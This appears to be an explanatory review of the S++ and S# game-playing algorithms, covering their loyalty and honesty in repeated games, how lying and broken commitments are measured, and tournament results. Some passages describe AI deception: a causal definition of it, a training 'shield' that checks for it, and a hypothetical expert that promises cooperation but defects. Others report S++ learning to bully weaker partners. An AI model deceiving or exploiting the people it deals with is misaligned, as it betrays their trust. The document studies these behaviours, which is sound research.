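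He also proved that, in the long run, either S++ earns at least the potential of the best expert, or that expert gets onto the shortlist and stays there. The proof assumes that S++ never underestimates an expert's potential and that it compares potentials with the lowest aspiration level so far. The program he tested uses the current aspiration level, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to it, although he found that the two versions performed similarly. Even where the proof applies, S++ may not choose the best expert from the shortlist.

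### When S++ stays with cooperation

S++ uses the older algorithm, S, to choose from the shortlist. In the 2014 version, S keeps the expert it has been following with probability

min(1, (*R*/*α*)^*k*),

where *k* is the number of different outcomes that have occurred since the last review. (The sentence below the formula in Crandall's paper gives this as the probability of switching, apparently by mistake.) Otherwise S picks an expert at random. In steady mutual cooperation only one outcome occurs, so *k* is 1 and the probability is 3/*α*, or 1 if the aspiration level is no higher than 3:

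| Aspiration level | Chance that S keeps a cooperating expert | Can S++ shortlist the experts that offer mutual cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | No |
| 3.9 | 77% | No |
| 3.81 | 79% | No |
| 3.73 | 80% | No |
| 3 or lower | 100% | Yes |

As long as the aspiration level is above 3, S is likely to give up cooperation before long, because there is the same chance of this at each review. S++ is stricter, since it does not shortlist an expert with a potential of 3 until the aspiration level has dropped to 3.

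Steady cooperation can't bring the aspiration level down that far, so S++ has to go through some worse rounds first. Suppose it starts at 4 and plays a bullying strategy against a partner who refuses to give in. If both defect, S++ averages 1 point a round, and with *λ*^*m* at 0.9 its aspiration level falls to 3.7, 3.43, 3.19 and then 2.97, which puts the experts that offer mutual cooperation on the shortlist. At the 2014 value of *λ* this would take about 40 rounds, so the starting level matters a lot in a 50-round game.

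Once S++ picks one of these experts and the partner cooperates, it earns 3 points a round, which is above its aspiration level of 2.97. The formula then gives a probability of 1, so S++ keeps the expert. Its aspiration level rises toward 3 but never passes it, so every later review has the same result. S++ therefore keeps cooperating and never tries defecting, even though it might get 5 points by defecting against a partner who doesn't retaliate.

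S# is loyal because it doesn't keep testing alternatives when things are going well. Many other learning algorithms do, and each test looks like a betrayal to the partner.

The same rule can also keep S++ in a bad arrangement. If a partner has exploited S++ so often that the aspiration level of S++ is below 1, an expert that defects in every round can stay in place, because the 1 point it earns from mutual defection meets that level. The formulas for S++ contain nothing like the trembles that can unsettle mutual defection in the model of Karandikar and colleagues.

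At aspiration levels somewhat above 1, S++ keeps looking for a better outcome than mutual defection. Lowering the aspiration level adds experts to the shortlist without removing those that aim for higher payoffs, so S++ can go back to offering cooperation. In the 2015 maze study, Oudah and colleagues observed that S++ still tried the cooperative route every few rounds after ending up in mutual defection with some participants.

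Two overrides in the 2014 version can replace the usual choice. The first protects S++ from long-term exploitation by making it play the maximin strategy if its total payoff falls far enough below what that strategy would have guaranteed. With Crandall's settings, the shortfall in the 0-1-3-5 game must exceed 500 points. S++ can fall behind by at most 1 point a round, so this protection can't take effect in a 50-round game.

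The second override matters more for loyalty. S++ follows its best-reply expert if that expert is on the shortlist and has earned at least as much per round as every other expert on it. Crandall added this because S sometimes failed to learn the best reply to partners whose strategy never changed. But the best reply to someone who always cooperates is to defect, so the override could lead S++ to break off cooperation with a partner who seems unlikely to retaliate. Crandall reports that the overrides often played no part, but they are still a reason to treat loyalty as a strong tendency of the algorithm rather than a guarantee.

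### How the strategies produce speech

Most learning algorithms store what they learn as numbers that are hard to put into sentences. The experts in S++ are easier to describe because each one represents a recognisable plan, such as "cooperate, and punish anyone who doesn't". Crandall and colleagues used this to give S# the ability to speak.

Each expert has its own finite-state machine, a small program that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Events in the game move it from one state to another, and some of these moves produce a message. The machine for a trigger strategy follows the stages of its plan. The messages here come from the 2015 version, which spoke to participants through a small robot:

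| Event | What the trigger strategy does | Example of a message |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm selects this expert | Offers mutual cooperation and threatens punishment | "Let's cooperate with each other." |
| The round pays well enough | Continues to cooperate | "Excellent!" |
| The partner deviates and profits | Starts to punish | "You will pay for this!" |
| The punishment costs the partner points | Continues to punish | "Serves you right, jerk." |
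| The partner has lost what it gained | Returns to cooperation | "I forgive you." |

An expectant follower does not punish its partner, so its machine produces reproaches instead of threats. If the partner defects, it may respond with "You betrayed me!" or ask the partner to stop for the sake of their relationship. The partner can therefore learn something about what will happen next from a trigger strategy's threats and a follower's complaints.

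The machines also vary their messages over time. In the 2015 version, a trigger strategy that offers mutual cooperation sends the partner praise after each of the first five satisfactory rounds, nothing after the sixth, and "Sweet. We are getting rich." after the seventh. After that, it comments only if something goes wrong.

Oudah and colleagues divide these messages into feedback and planning messages. Feedback, such as praise or insults, is about what has already happened. In planning messages, the algorithm says what it intends to do or proposes what both players should do. Only planning messages can be lies in the sense used here.

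The messages refer to ideas such as fairness, expectations, punishment and forgiveness, which apply to any game, so the same machines work in all of them. Only the proposals depend on the game. In a game with one move per round, S# can propose an exact pair of actions or a sequence of pairs. In the Block Game, where a full plan would be too long to state, it uses general descriptions such as "Let's cooperate" or "I get the higher payoff" and leaves the partner to work out the details.

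The messages tend to match the actions because the same expert generates both. When S# chooses a trigger strategy that offers mutual cooperation, that strategy determines both what S# does and what it proposes. In the preprint, Crandall and colleagues call the result the algorithm's "stream of consciousness". S# has no separate step for working out what the partner would like to hear, so it has no opportunity to choose a false message for gain.

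However, S# stops sending messages when its partner repeatedly ignores its proposals. Crandall and colleagues give two reasons for this. A player who honestly reveals its plans is easier to exploit, and people often use silence to punish someone or show displeasure.

### How S# responds to proposals

The 2015 version talked but did not use what people said to it. S# does use it, comparing the partner's latest proposal with the compromises its own experts are based on. If any experts both meet its aspiration level and fit the proposal, S# chooses among them.

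Suppose S# has an aspiration level of 2.8 and the partner proposes that both cooperate. The trigger strategy and the follower built on mutual cooperation both have a potential of 3 and fit the proposal, so S# for now considers only those two experts. It no longer has to find out by trial and error whether the partner is interested in cooperating, which may save the pair many rounds of conflict.

If the partner instead proposes an arrangement that gives S# only 1.5 points a round, no expert that fits the proposal meets the aspiration level. S# then chooses from its usual shortlist, as if the partner had proposed nothing. A partner's proposal can therefore steer S# only toward a compromise that already meets the aspiration level.

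This openness can hurt S# if the partner lies. Crandall and colleagues give the example of a partner who keeps proposing mutual cooperation in the 0-1-3-5 game and then fails to follow through. S# would accept the proposal every time, as long as its aspiration level is no higher than 3.

The outcome depends on which expert S# picks. The follower cooperates and gets nothing while the partner gets 5. S# therefore has an average payoff of zero when it reviews its choice, and the 2014 formula gives it zero chance of keeping the follower. But if S# still accepts the partner's latest proposal, it can choose only between the follower and the trigger strategy, so a random choice will be the follower half the time.

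The trigger strategy is better at making the lie unprofitable. If the partner defects in every round, the trigger strategy cooperates once, punishes for two rounds and then repeats the cycle. The partner gets 5, 1 and 1, an average of about 2.3 a round, which is less than the 3 it could have had by keeping its word. S# gets 0, 1 and 1, an average of about 0.7, which is less than the 1 point a round it could guarantee itself by always defecting.

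To limit this damage, S# listens to its partner less often the more the partner fails to follow through on its own proposals. When it doesn't listen, it uses its usual shortlist, which can include the maximin strategy and the model-based learner once S#'s aspiration level is low enough. Crandall and colleagues' supplement gives the exact rules for when S# stops listening and when it stops talking.

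This safeguard responds to broken commitments whether or not the partner was lying, because S# cannot observe the partner's plans.

### What S# is rewarded for

S# learns only from its own payoff. Its aspiration level follows its average payoff, and it compares its earnings with that level to decide whether to keep or drop an expert. An expert's potential is an estimate of what S# could earn. The partner's payoff helps determine which compromises S# lists before the game and how long a punishment lasts during it, but S# gets no extra reward for fair outcomes, true messages or kept promises.

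In 2014, Crandall proposed judging algorithms like S++ by their disappointment, which is essentially Arora and colleagues' policy regret applied to complete strategies instead of single actions. Against any given partner, the algorithm with the lowest disappointment always has the highest payoff, so the aim is to earn as much as possible.

S++ cooperates when this seems to be the best it can get. In Chicken, its best reply to Bully is to give in, and it learns to do so. Against a reinforcement learner that adapts to it, S++ becomes the bully and takes the higher payoff. Crandall and colleagues describe it as cooperating with like-minded partners and exploiting weaker ones. S++ is loyal once the pair has established cooperation, but it may have tried to take more before then.

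S#'s honesty comes from the state machines that the programmers attached to the experts, and S# doesn't change these machines as it plays. Its messages can still affect what it learns. If a threat persuades the partner to cooperate, the expert that produced the threat earns more, and S# is more likely to keep using that expert. But every expert's messages describe its own plan, so S# can only learn which of several truthful strategies earns the most.

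S# avoids lying because none of the experts it was given lie. Its selection rule is based only on payoffs, so it would not screen out a dishonest expert. Suppose a programmer added an expert that proposes mutual cooperation but always defects. This expert would earn 5 points a round against a partner who believed it, and nothing in the rule would make S# drop it until the partner stopped cooperating.

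Loyalty depends more on learning. S# has to discover from experience that it can't get more than 3 points a round before it will settle for mutual cooperation, and it has to find a partner who will cooperate. But people wrote the rule that keeps it cooperating once it is satisfied. Crandall's statement that S# "learns to maintain cooperation" is only partly right, because S# learns what to expect and which expert achieves it but doesn't learn to be loyal.

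Both properties have limits. S# can drop an announced plan at its next review, and it is more likely to do so when the plan is a punishment, because punishing lowers its own payoffs too. Suppose S# threatens two rounds of punishment and reviews its strategy after the first. If the review covers only the partner's defection and that first round, S# has averaged half a point per round. With an aspiration level of 3, the 2014 formula gives S# at most a one in six chance of keeping the strategy behind the threat.

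The 2015 version had messages for such changes. When the algorithm switched experts, it could announce "I've changed my mind", and when the switch cancelled a punishment, it could add "I'll let you off this time". By the definitions used here, the original threat was a broken commitment, not a lie. A partner who hears "I'll let you off this time" at least knows that the threat no longer applies. If S# has gone silent when it changes its plan, the partner has to work this out from its actions.

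Honesty also doesn't make S# fair. In the 0-1-3-5 game, it can follow the trigger strategy that targets 4 points a round, announce that target, threaten to punish a partner who refuses, and carry out the threat. S# then tells no lies and breaks no commitments, but a partner who gives in gets 1.5 points a round instead of 3. S# would not count as disloyal either, because the S# studies measure loyalty only once both players have cooperated for two rounds in a row, and here they both cooperate only every second round.

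## How lying and lasting cooperation are measured

Whether a player is considered honest or loyal depends on what researchers count and what they can observe. The log below is an invented ten-round stretch of the 0-1-3-5 game, short enough to calculate each measure by hand. C means cooperate and D means defect. Player A proposes mutual cooperation in every round, and player B does so from round 3 on.

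| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's action** | D | C | C | C | C | D | D | C | C | C |
| **B's action** | D | D | C | C | C | C | D | C | C | C |
| **A's payoff** | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **B's payoff** | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Five measures need nothing more than this log and the list of proposals:

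| Measure | What researchers count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | Share of rounds in which the pair plays the Nash bargaining solution | 6 of 10 |
| Speed | Rounds until the pair has cooperated twice in a row | 4 |
| Lasting cooperation | Share of pairs that never deviate after that | This pair fails, because A defects in round 6 |
| Broken commitments | Share of a player's proposals that its own next action does not match | A: 3 of 10; B: 1 of 8 |
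| Average payoff | Total points divided by the number of rounds | 2.5 each |

### What the cooperation measures miss

Crandall and colleagues report how quickly pairs start cooperating as a curve showing, for each round, the share of pairs that have cooperated twice in a row by then. The curve stays below 100% if some pairs never do so, whereas an average time would have to leave those pairs out.

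The measure of lasting cooperation gives no credit for resuming cooperation after a break. The pair in the log cooperates again in round 8 but gets the same score as a pair that never does. The two players also share one score, so it doesn't show that A was the one who broke off cooperation. To tell the players apart, researchers could count how often each one cooperates right after a round of mutual cooperation. A does so 4 times out of 5, and B does so all 5 times.

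This measure is even stricter in longer games. If a pair establishes cooperation in round 4 and then has a 2% chance of deviating in each round, it has an 89% chance of never deviating in a game of 10 rounds, but only a 39% chance in a game of 50. In games of the same length, pairs that start cooperating early have more rounds in which they could deviate than pairs that start late.

Average payoff doesn't show how the players got their points. Two players who took turns exploiting each other for all ten rounds would also average 2.5 each, without any mutual cooperation. The equal averages also don't show who lost points when cooperation broke down in round 6. A got 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation, so it lost nothing by deviating. B got 1 point over those two rounds instead of 6. Their overall totals are equal only because B had gained 5 points on A in round 2.

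Payoffs are also hard to compare between games, since cooperation yields 84 in Chicken and 60 in the scaled Prisoner's Dilemma. Oudah and colleagues therefore subtract the average payoff of all players in a game from each player's payoff and divide by the standard deviation. A score of 0.5 means a player did half a standard deviation better than average in that game. The average could be low, so a high score doesn't show that the player cooperated much.

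The same study measures "partner cooperation", the share of rounds in which the partner's action gave the player the highest payoff available, given the player's own action. In the log, this is 7 of 10 for each player. But in the Alternator Game, the measure can rate both players as fully cooperative even when their payoffs are very unequal. If one player gets 100 in every round and the other gets 40, each is still giving the other the highest payoff available. Under the Nash bargaining solution, they should take turns.

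A more informative record sorts rounds by who came out ahead. Oudah and colleagues use four types: fair, dominated by the machine, dominated by the person, and dysfunctional. The log has six fair rounds, one dominated by each player, and two dysfunctional ones. They plot these shares in blocks of five rounds, which helps distinguish a passing conflict from a lasting unfair arrangement. For example, if A defected every second round and B always cooperated, half the rounds would be fair and half dominated by A throughout the game. The speed measure would show only that this pair never established cooperation, and the average payoffs of 4 and 1.5 would not show whether A's advantage was steady.

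### What counts as a broken commitment

The rate of broken commitments depends on which proposals count as commitments. In round 1, A proposes cooperation, but B has proposed nothing. If only plans that both players proposed count, A broke 2 of 8 commitments instead of 3 of 10. If A had instead said "Let's always cooperate" once, in round 1, it would have broken its only commitment, a rate of 1 of 1.

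Oudah and colleagues made proposals easy to identify by having participants choose them from a list. A player could propose a pair of actions for the round, the same pair for every round, or an alternation between two pairs. Participants could also write up to 30 messages of their own, but could not use them to propose actions. A count based on the list would miss commitments typed in these messages, such as "I won't do that again."

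B's only broken proposal comes in round 7, right after A exploited B, so B may have been retaliating, though it might have been planning to defect anyway. Oudah and colleagues count how often a player defects immediately after its partner exploits it. B did so on its one opportunity, while A cooperated in round 3 after B exploited it in round 2.

S# has a message that announces a punishment. In B's place, a trigger strategy would have sent it instead of proposing cooperation again, and the same defection would not have counted as a broken commitment. The participants' list of ready-made messages contained no threats. A comparison of rates could therefore favour S# partly because it has more ways to announce what it is about to do.

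Changes of plan cause a similar problem. The count is the same whether A's proposal in round 6 was sincere or a lie.

A player can also improve its record by staying silent. If A had said nothing in rounds 1, 6 and 7, it would have broken 0 of 7 proposals with the same actions. One version of S# in the companion study never sends messages, so it cannot break a commitment. Participants still rated it less trustworthy than two versions that talked politely or factually.

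Even the versions that talk sometimes stay silent. Under the rule Oudah and colleagues give, the algorithm always speaks at first. Each time the partner fails to follow a proposal, the algorithm's probability of speaking drops by 10 percentage points, reaching 10% after nine failures. An algorithm in A's position would be down to 70% by round 8, because B didn't follow its proposals in rounds 1, 2 and 7. S# therefore makes more proposals to partners who follow them, and those proposals are probably the easiest to keep.

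Crandall told BYU that about half of the participants lied, which seems to refer to broken commitments. He told Inverse that participants were dishonest because about half "chose to not follow through on their proposals" at some point. This figure includes everyone who broke at least one proposal, regardless of how often they did so. Both A and B would be in the dishonest half. If everyone made 50 proposals and had a 1.4% chance of breaking each one, about half would break at least one.

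How researchers interpret a defection also affects estimates of what honesty and loyalty would achieve, such as Crandall and colleagues' estimate for people. In the log, making only A loyal after round 4 raises mutual cooperation to 7 rounds if B would have defected in round 7 anyway, or to 8 if B was retaliating.

### Deception as a cause of someone else's decision

A lie depends on what the sender plans, but deception also depends on how the target responds. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate a definition that Ward and three other co-authors developed from causal models of games. It relies only on how players behave, or would behave in other circumstances:

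- A player believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement is false.
- A player intends to cause an outcome if that outcome is a sufficient reason for choosing its policy over some alternative. If the outcome were certain to happen anyway, the player would be willing to switch to the alternative.
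- A sender deceives a target if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target believes something false, and the sender does not believe it.

Their first example is a war game. The signaller has a 90% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack. The target wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack. It also gets 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

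If the target attacks only when the signaller retreats, a weak signaller gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, so it defends. The target then holds back, as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, although it would attack if it knew the signaller was weak. The target therefore has a false belief under the definition above.

To check the signaller's intention, suppose the target never attacked. A weak signaller would then get 3 points for retreating and only 2 for defending, so it would retreat. A weak signaller that defends must therefore be trying to prevent an attack. It doesn't believe that it is strong, so this is deception, even though neither player has sent a message.

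In round 6 of the log, A falsely says it will cooperate. B believes this, in this sense, only if B would have defected had it learned that A was about to defect. If B plays tit-for-tat, it copies A's cooperation from round 5 whatever it learns about A's plans, so A can lie to B but cannot deceive it.

Whether A intended to cause B's cooperation, by this test, also depends on which alternative policy researchers choose for comparison. If only the payoffs from round 6 count and B is certain to cooperate, A would get 5 points by defecting with or without a proposal, so it would be willing to stay silent. Compared with silence, then, A made the proposal to get B to cooperate. If the alternative is instead to propose cooperation and keep to it, A would still prefer to defect, because it would get 5 points rather than 3. B's cooperation does not explain that choice, so under this comparison A did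 not intend to cause it.

A log alone isn't enough to answer these questions, because they concern what the players would have done in situations that never arose. Sahbane and colleagues' checking program needs a model of the game, both players' policies and a reference policy for comparison. It goes through every possible setting of the chance events, of which there are two in the war game and six in their other game. They warn that exhaustive checking might become intractable in larger problems. A 50-round game with one coin toss per round would have about 10¹⁵ settings.

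The program also served as a "shield" during training, letting a learner adopt a better policy only if the check found no deception. With the shield, the learner found the best honest policy in both games. A rival method removed the learner's influence on the target's decision during training. This worked in the war game but failed in the other game, where the sender could score only by influencing the target's bet on a hidden number. Both were one-step games in which the target's policy stayed fixed, so they differ greatly from a repeated game with a partner who learns.

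### Measuring what the listener believes

Another approach is to ask the listener, before and after a message, how likely the speaker is to cooperate. Suppose B puts the chance that A will cooperate at 60% before reading A's proposal and at 90% afterwards, and A then defects. The message has moved B's belief 30 percentage points away from the truth. In a longer dialogue, researchers could repeat the question after every message and add up the changes.

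This measure requires knowing the listener's beliefs and the facts, but not the speaker's plan. It therefore measures how far a message misled the listener, not whether the speaker lied. A sincere proposal that A later abandoned would get the same score as a lie, and a lie that B ignored would score zero. The questions might also make B more suspicious.

Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Promises and Punishment*, measured beliefs in an experiment designed to make promises and deception observable. Participants faced a hold-up problem, in which one person can exploit another's investment, with an option to punish. They could send one message before play. The economists theorize that people become angry when they get less than they expected, and will then give up money to punish whoever is responsible. They conjecture that messages lead people to expect such punishment, which increases trust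 and cooperation.

Such belief data would help interpret round 7 of the log. If B had reported before round 6 that it was nearly certain A would cooperate, its defection would more plausibly be retaliation. If B had expected A to defect, disappointment would be a weaker explanation.

### Comparing the plan with the message

Researchers can check directly whether S# lies. If A were S#, they could pause the program just after it sent its proposal in round 6 and look up which expert it was following and that expert's state, which together determine both the message and the planned action. If the expert was going to cooperate, the proposal was honest, even if S# switched to another expert before the next action.

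Whether "Let's always cooperate" counts as honest is partly a matter of judgement. The message is an honest description of the expert's plan, but it overstates how much S# will cooperate.

People have no such record to inspect, and asking them about their plans works only if they answer truthfully. Experimenters can avoid this problem by having senders choose their action before they write the message, as Charness did in some of his sessions. A false message about the chosen action is then clearly a lie. But his results showed that this order changes how people communicate, so researchers can't use it to measure how often people would lie if they could decide later.

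A neural network, the kind of program behind language models, stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers. Researchers can read all these numbers, but none is labelled as the plan for the next round. If a network produces its message and its action in separate steps, it may not have selected an action when it sends the message.

Researchers can, however, run a network again from the same point in the game, which they cannot do with a person who remembers the first attempt. They can change the information the network receives about its partner's next move and see whether its action changes, as the causal definition of belief requires. They can also run it many times from the same proposal. If it promises to cooperate but does so in only 5 of 100 runs, the promise was a poor guide to its likely behavior, even if nobody can find a plan inside the network.

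## Computer tournaments between algorithms

Crandall and colleagues ran 25 algorithms, including S++, against one another in repeated games. The others included fixed strategies such as a generalised form of tit-for-tat, strategies evolved in simulations, and many kinds of learning algorithm. The players could not send messages, and without messages S# is identical to S++. The comparison therefore tests whether the algorithm can establish and keep cooperation, but not whether it is honest.

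### The games and the scores

All the games have two players with two actions each. If each player ranks the four possible outcomes without ties, there are 24 × 24 = 576 ways to fill in the payoff table. Swapping the labels on either player's actions doesn't change the game, so each game appears four times, leaving 144 different games. One of these is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In a quarter of these structures, the same outcome is best for both players, so they have to find it but have no reason to disagree about it. An algorithm that does well across the whole set can do more than play the Prisoner's Dilemma, but some of its success comes from games in which cooperating is easy.

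The algorithms played games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, and Crandall and colleagues ranked them on six metrics at each length:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| **Round-robin average** | Average payoff over all games and partners |
| **Best score** | Share of partners against which the algorithm earned more than any other algorithm did |
| **Worst-case score** | The algorithm's lowest score relative to the others |
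| **Replicator dynamic** | How common the algorithm is over 10,000 generations of simulated evolution, in which algorithms that earn more spread |
| **Two elimination tournaments** | How well the algorithm does as others drop out, under two sets of rules |

All six metrics depend on payoffs, and none of them counts rounds of mutual cooperation.

### How the algorithms ranked

With six metrics and three game lengths, each algorithm has 18 ranks. The table gives some of the results, with 1 as the best rank and 25 as the worst:

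| Algorithm | How it plays | Round-robin rank in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds | Mean of all 18 ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S++** | Chooses from a shortlist of experts by satisficing | 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 |
| **Bully** | Insists on the larger share | 3, 2, 1 | 4.8 |
| **Fictitious play** | Makes the best reply to the partner's past mix of actions | 2, 8, 14 | 8.1 |
| **Q-learning** | Learns from its own payoffs what each action is worth | 17, 17, 7 | 14.4 |
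| **Generalised tit-for-tat** | Offers a compromise and punishes refusal | 11, 14, 22 | 15.3 |
| **Exp3** | Minimises regret | 19, 23, 11 | 17.2 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | Repeats an action that paid well and otherwise switches | 9, 17, 24 | 17.6 |
| **Random** | Picks actions at random | 24, 25, 25 | 24.4 |

S++ came first in 15 of its 18 rankings and second in the other three. Fictitious play beat it on best score in the shortest games. In the longest games, Bully beat it on best score and in one of the elimination tournaments, and tied with it on round-robin average, but ranked only 20th on worst-case score. The overall runner-up, Manipulator, had a mean rank of 3.7 and never ranked below eighth.

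Generalised tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift both do well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they fell in the rankings as the games got longer. Crandall and colleagues explain that these strategies don't adapt effectively to their partners. Longer games also gave slow learners time to overtake them. Q-learning, for example, rose from 17th to 7th. The two strategies could therefore have lost places without earning less per round.

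The regret minimisers did poorly, as the theory would suggest, since minimising regret leads to defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Exp3, GIGA-WoLF and WMA had mean ranks between 17 and 20. Exp3's best result was sixth place on worst-case score in the longest games, which fits with regret minimisation being good at limiting losses.

The 100-round results are the most relevant to games with people. Fictitious play came second at that length, with an average rank of 2.3 over the six metrics. It did so even though it defects in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the best reply to any mix of actions. An algorithm can therefore do well in this tournament without cooperating where cooperation is hardest, so the ranks alone don't show that S++ cooperates there.

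### Playing against a copy

Self-play, in which an algorithm plays a copy of itself, gives more direct evidence. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, ran eight algorithms this way in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 50 trials each. Their payoffs are those of the 0-1-3-5 game divided by five. Converted back to that scale, the results were:

| Algorithms | Average payoff per round |
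|---|---|
| **S++** | Reached 3 (mutual cooperation) within 100 rounds |
| **Fictitious play and a model-based learner** | Fell to 1 (mutual defection) within 100 rounds |
| **Exp3, S, Sarsa, WoLF-PHC and M-Qubed** | Stayed between 2 and 2.25 for well over 100 rounds |

Two players choosing at random would average 2.25 each, so the five algorithms in the last row had learned little by then. They typically later learned either to cooperate or to defect, but this could take thousands of rounds.

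S++ was slower to cooperate in Chicken, where two copies first try to force each other to yield. They sometimes took more than 50 rounds to settle on both yielding, so they may do badly in games of about that length even if they eventually cooperate.

Crandall and colleagues later measured how quickly pairs of machines established cooperation and how often it then lasted. They ran 50 trials each of Chicken, the Alternator Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma for every pairing. According to the paper, S# had a greater combined ability than the other selection rules to reach cooperation quickly and then maintain it. Another rule could still have been better at one of these, but not both.

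Messages also helped when both players were machines. Without messages, S++ pairs cooperated about as often in these games as pairs that could talk and included at least one person. With messages, two copies of S# established cooperation far more consistently. Snow reported that the machine-only pairs were cooperating almost 100% of the time by the end of the game.

### What makes the cooperation last

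S++ could owe its success to its experts or to the way it chooses among them. The comparison helps to separate these explanations because it includes other selection rules with the same experts, as well as versions with a simpler set. EEE usually follows the expert that has earned the most but sometimes tries another at random. Exp3 also chooses at random, favouring experts that have paid well. The mean ranks were:

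| Selection rule | Full set of experts | Simpler set |
|---|---|---|
| **S++** (shortlist, then satisficing) | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| **S** (satisficing without a shortlist) | 6.4 | Not in the comparison |
| **EEE** | 9.1 | 15.7 |
| **Exp3** | 17.2 | 20.9 |

Performance depends on both the experts and the rule for selecting among them. With simpler experts, S++ fell about five places on average, and EEE and Exp3 also did worse. But S++ with the simpler experts still ranked above EEE and Exp3 with the full set.

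The ranks of some simple strategies support the same conclusion. Three other competitors are similar or identical to experts that S++ can follow: generalised tit-for-tat (mean rank 15.3), the model-based learner MBRL-1 (8.5) and Bully (4.8). S++ outranked all three, probably because each does well only with some partners and S++ can switch experts when one isn't working.

The selection rule affects loyalty because an algorithm that keeps experimenting will eventually interrupt cooperation. Suppose two copies of a learner are cooperating in the 0-1-3-5 game. Every ten rounds, each reviews its choice of expert and has a 5% chance of trying another at random. Over 50 rounds, the two make ten reviews in total, so the chance that neither tries anything new is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Over 1,000 rounds, it falls to about 1 in 28,000. Some of the experts they try might also cooperate, but others will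 defect. S++ does not experiment at a fixed rate.

Comparing S with S++ isolates the effect of the shortlist more closely. Adding it improved the mean rank from 6.4 to 1.2. EEE and Exp3 had no shortlist, and might have closed some of the gap with one. In *Learning in Real-Time in Repeated Games Using Experts*, Crandall found that adding a layer of this general kind improved four different expert algorithms. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe S++ as a member of the family that came out of this work, in which a "meta-algorithm" trims the list of experts before the selection rule chooses one.

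These comparisons are good evidence that the selection rule raises payoffs. The evidence that it also makes cooperation last comes from only three games, while the ranks cover all 144 structures. The explanation is still convincing because the formulas for S++ predict that it stays loyal during steady cooperation, and the self-play results agree.

### When S++ exploits its partner

S++ doesn't cooperate with everyone. Crandall and colleagues show how it behaves in Chicken with three kinds of partner, averaging over 50 trials. With the Chicken payoffs given earlier, the outcomes that S++ learns would pay:

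| Partner | What S++ learns to do | Payoff to S++ | Payoff to partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A copy of S++** | Yield, after failing to bully | 84 | 84 |
| **MBRL-2, a learner that adapts** | Stand firm while the partner yields | 100 | 33 |
| **Bully** | Yield while the partner stands firm | 33 | 100 |

S++ starts with high aspirations in all three cases, but only MBRL-2 meets them by yielding. In the other two cases, S++ has reason to lower its aspirations.

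The shortlist helps S++ exploit other players as well as cooperate with them. Plain S does not learn to bully MBRL-2 consistently, and Crandall and colleagues conclude that the shortlist lets S++ "teach" MBRL-2 to accept being bullied. This is presumably because the shortlist limits S++ to demanding experts at the start, so MBRL-2 faces the same demand round after round.

When S++ exploits MBRL-2, it fails completely at mutual cooperation as defined here. MBRL-2 gets only its maximin value, so its gain is zero, which makes the product of the two players' gains zero. The pair also earns 133 points a round instead of the 168 it would earn if both yielded. But S++ gets 16 points more than it would from mutual cooperation, which counts in its favour in the tournament.

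If MBRL-2 gives in before the pair has established cooperation, S++ can exploit it without this counting as disloyalty. S++'s loyalty therefore mainly benefits partners that can hold out for a fair arrangement. Crandall designed S++ to maximise its own payoffs, with no regard for its partner's payoffs that would stop it from exploiting a weaker player.

### What the ranking depends on

An algorithm's rank depends on which other algorithms are in the pool. Suppose three simple strategies play the 0-1-3-5 game for 100 rounds against one another and against copies of themselves:

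| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 300 | 0 | 300 | 600 |
| **Always defect** | 500 | 100 | 104 | 704 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 300 | 99 | 300 | 699 |

Always defecting wins narrowly because one of its partners never retaliates. If a second tit-for-tat player replaces that partner, tit-for-tat wins instead. Each tit-for-tat player earns 699 points in total, while the constant defector earns 308.

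The replicator dynamic and the elimination tournaments reduce this problem, since algorithms that do well only by exploiting weak partners lose ground as those partners disappear. S++ ranked first under the replicator dynamic at all three game lengths, and first or second in both elimination tournaments. Crandall and colleagues also report that its performance stayed high in each class of game and with each class of partner. S++ is therefore unlikely to have won only by exploiting a few weak partners.

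A more serious concern is that the researchers were testing their own algorithm, S++. They chose the other algorithms and how to implement them, and a learner's results can depend heavily on settings such as how fast it learns. Two of the other algorithms, S and a simplified S++, were closely related to S++. S++ dates from 2014, three years before the preprint of the comparison, so the group is less likely to have built it for this test. But the choice of algorithms and settings could still have favoured it. Crandall provides the code for the comparison on request, so other researchers can check how much these choices matter.

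S++ also had access to its partner's payoffs, an advantage that many learners are designed to do without. *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) studies games in which a learner can see its partner's actions but not its partner's payoffs. In such a game, S++ could not calculate its compromises in the usual way because it would not know which outcomes its partner might accept.

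This information doesn't fully explain why S++ won, because EEE and Exp3 also had it when they used the full set of experts, and they still ranked well below S++. But it does limit where the result applies. In a real negotiation, each side may know little about what the other wants and may have reasons to misrepresent its own preferences.

The assumption of perfect information also rules out misunderstandings. If a player occasionally saw a cooperative action as a defection, a trigger strategy would punish a partner who had done nothing wrong, and the partner might retaliate. The ranks don't measure how well S++ would recover from this. Crandall and colleagues leave games with imperfect information for future work, along with games with more than two players or payoffs that change from round to round.

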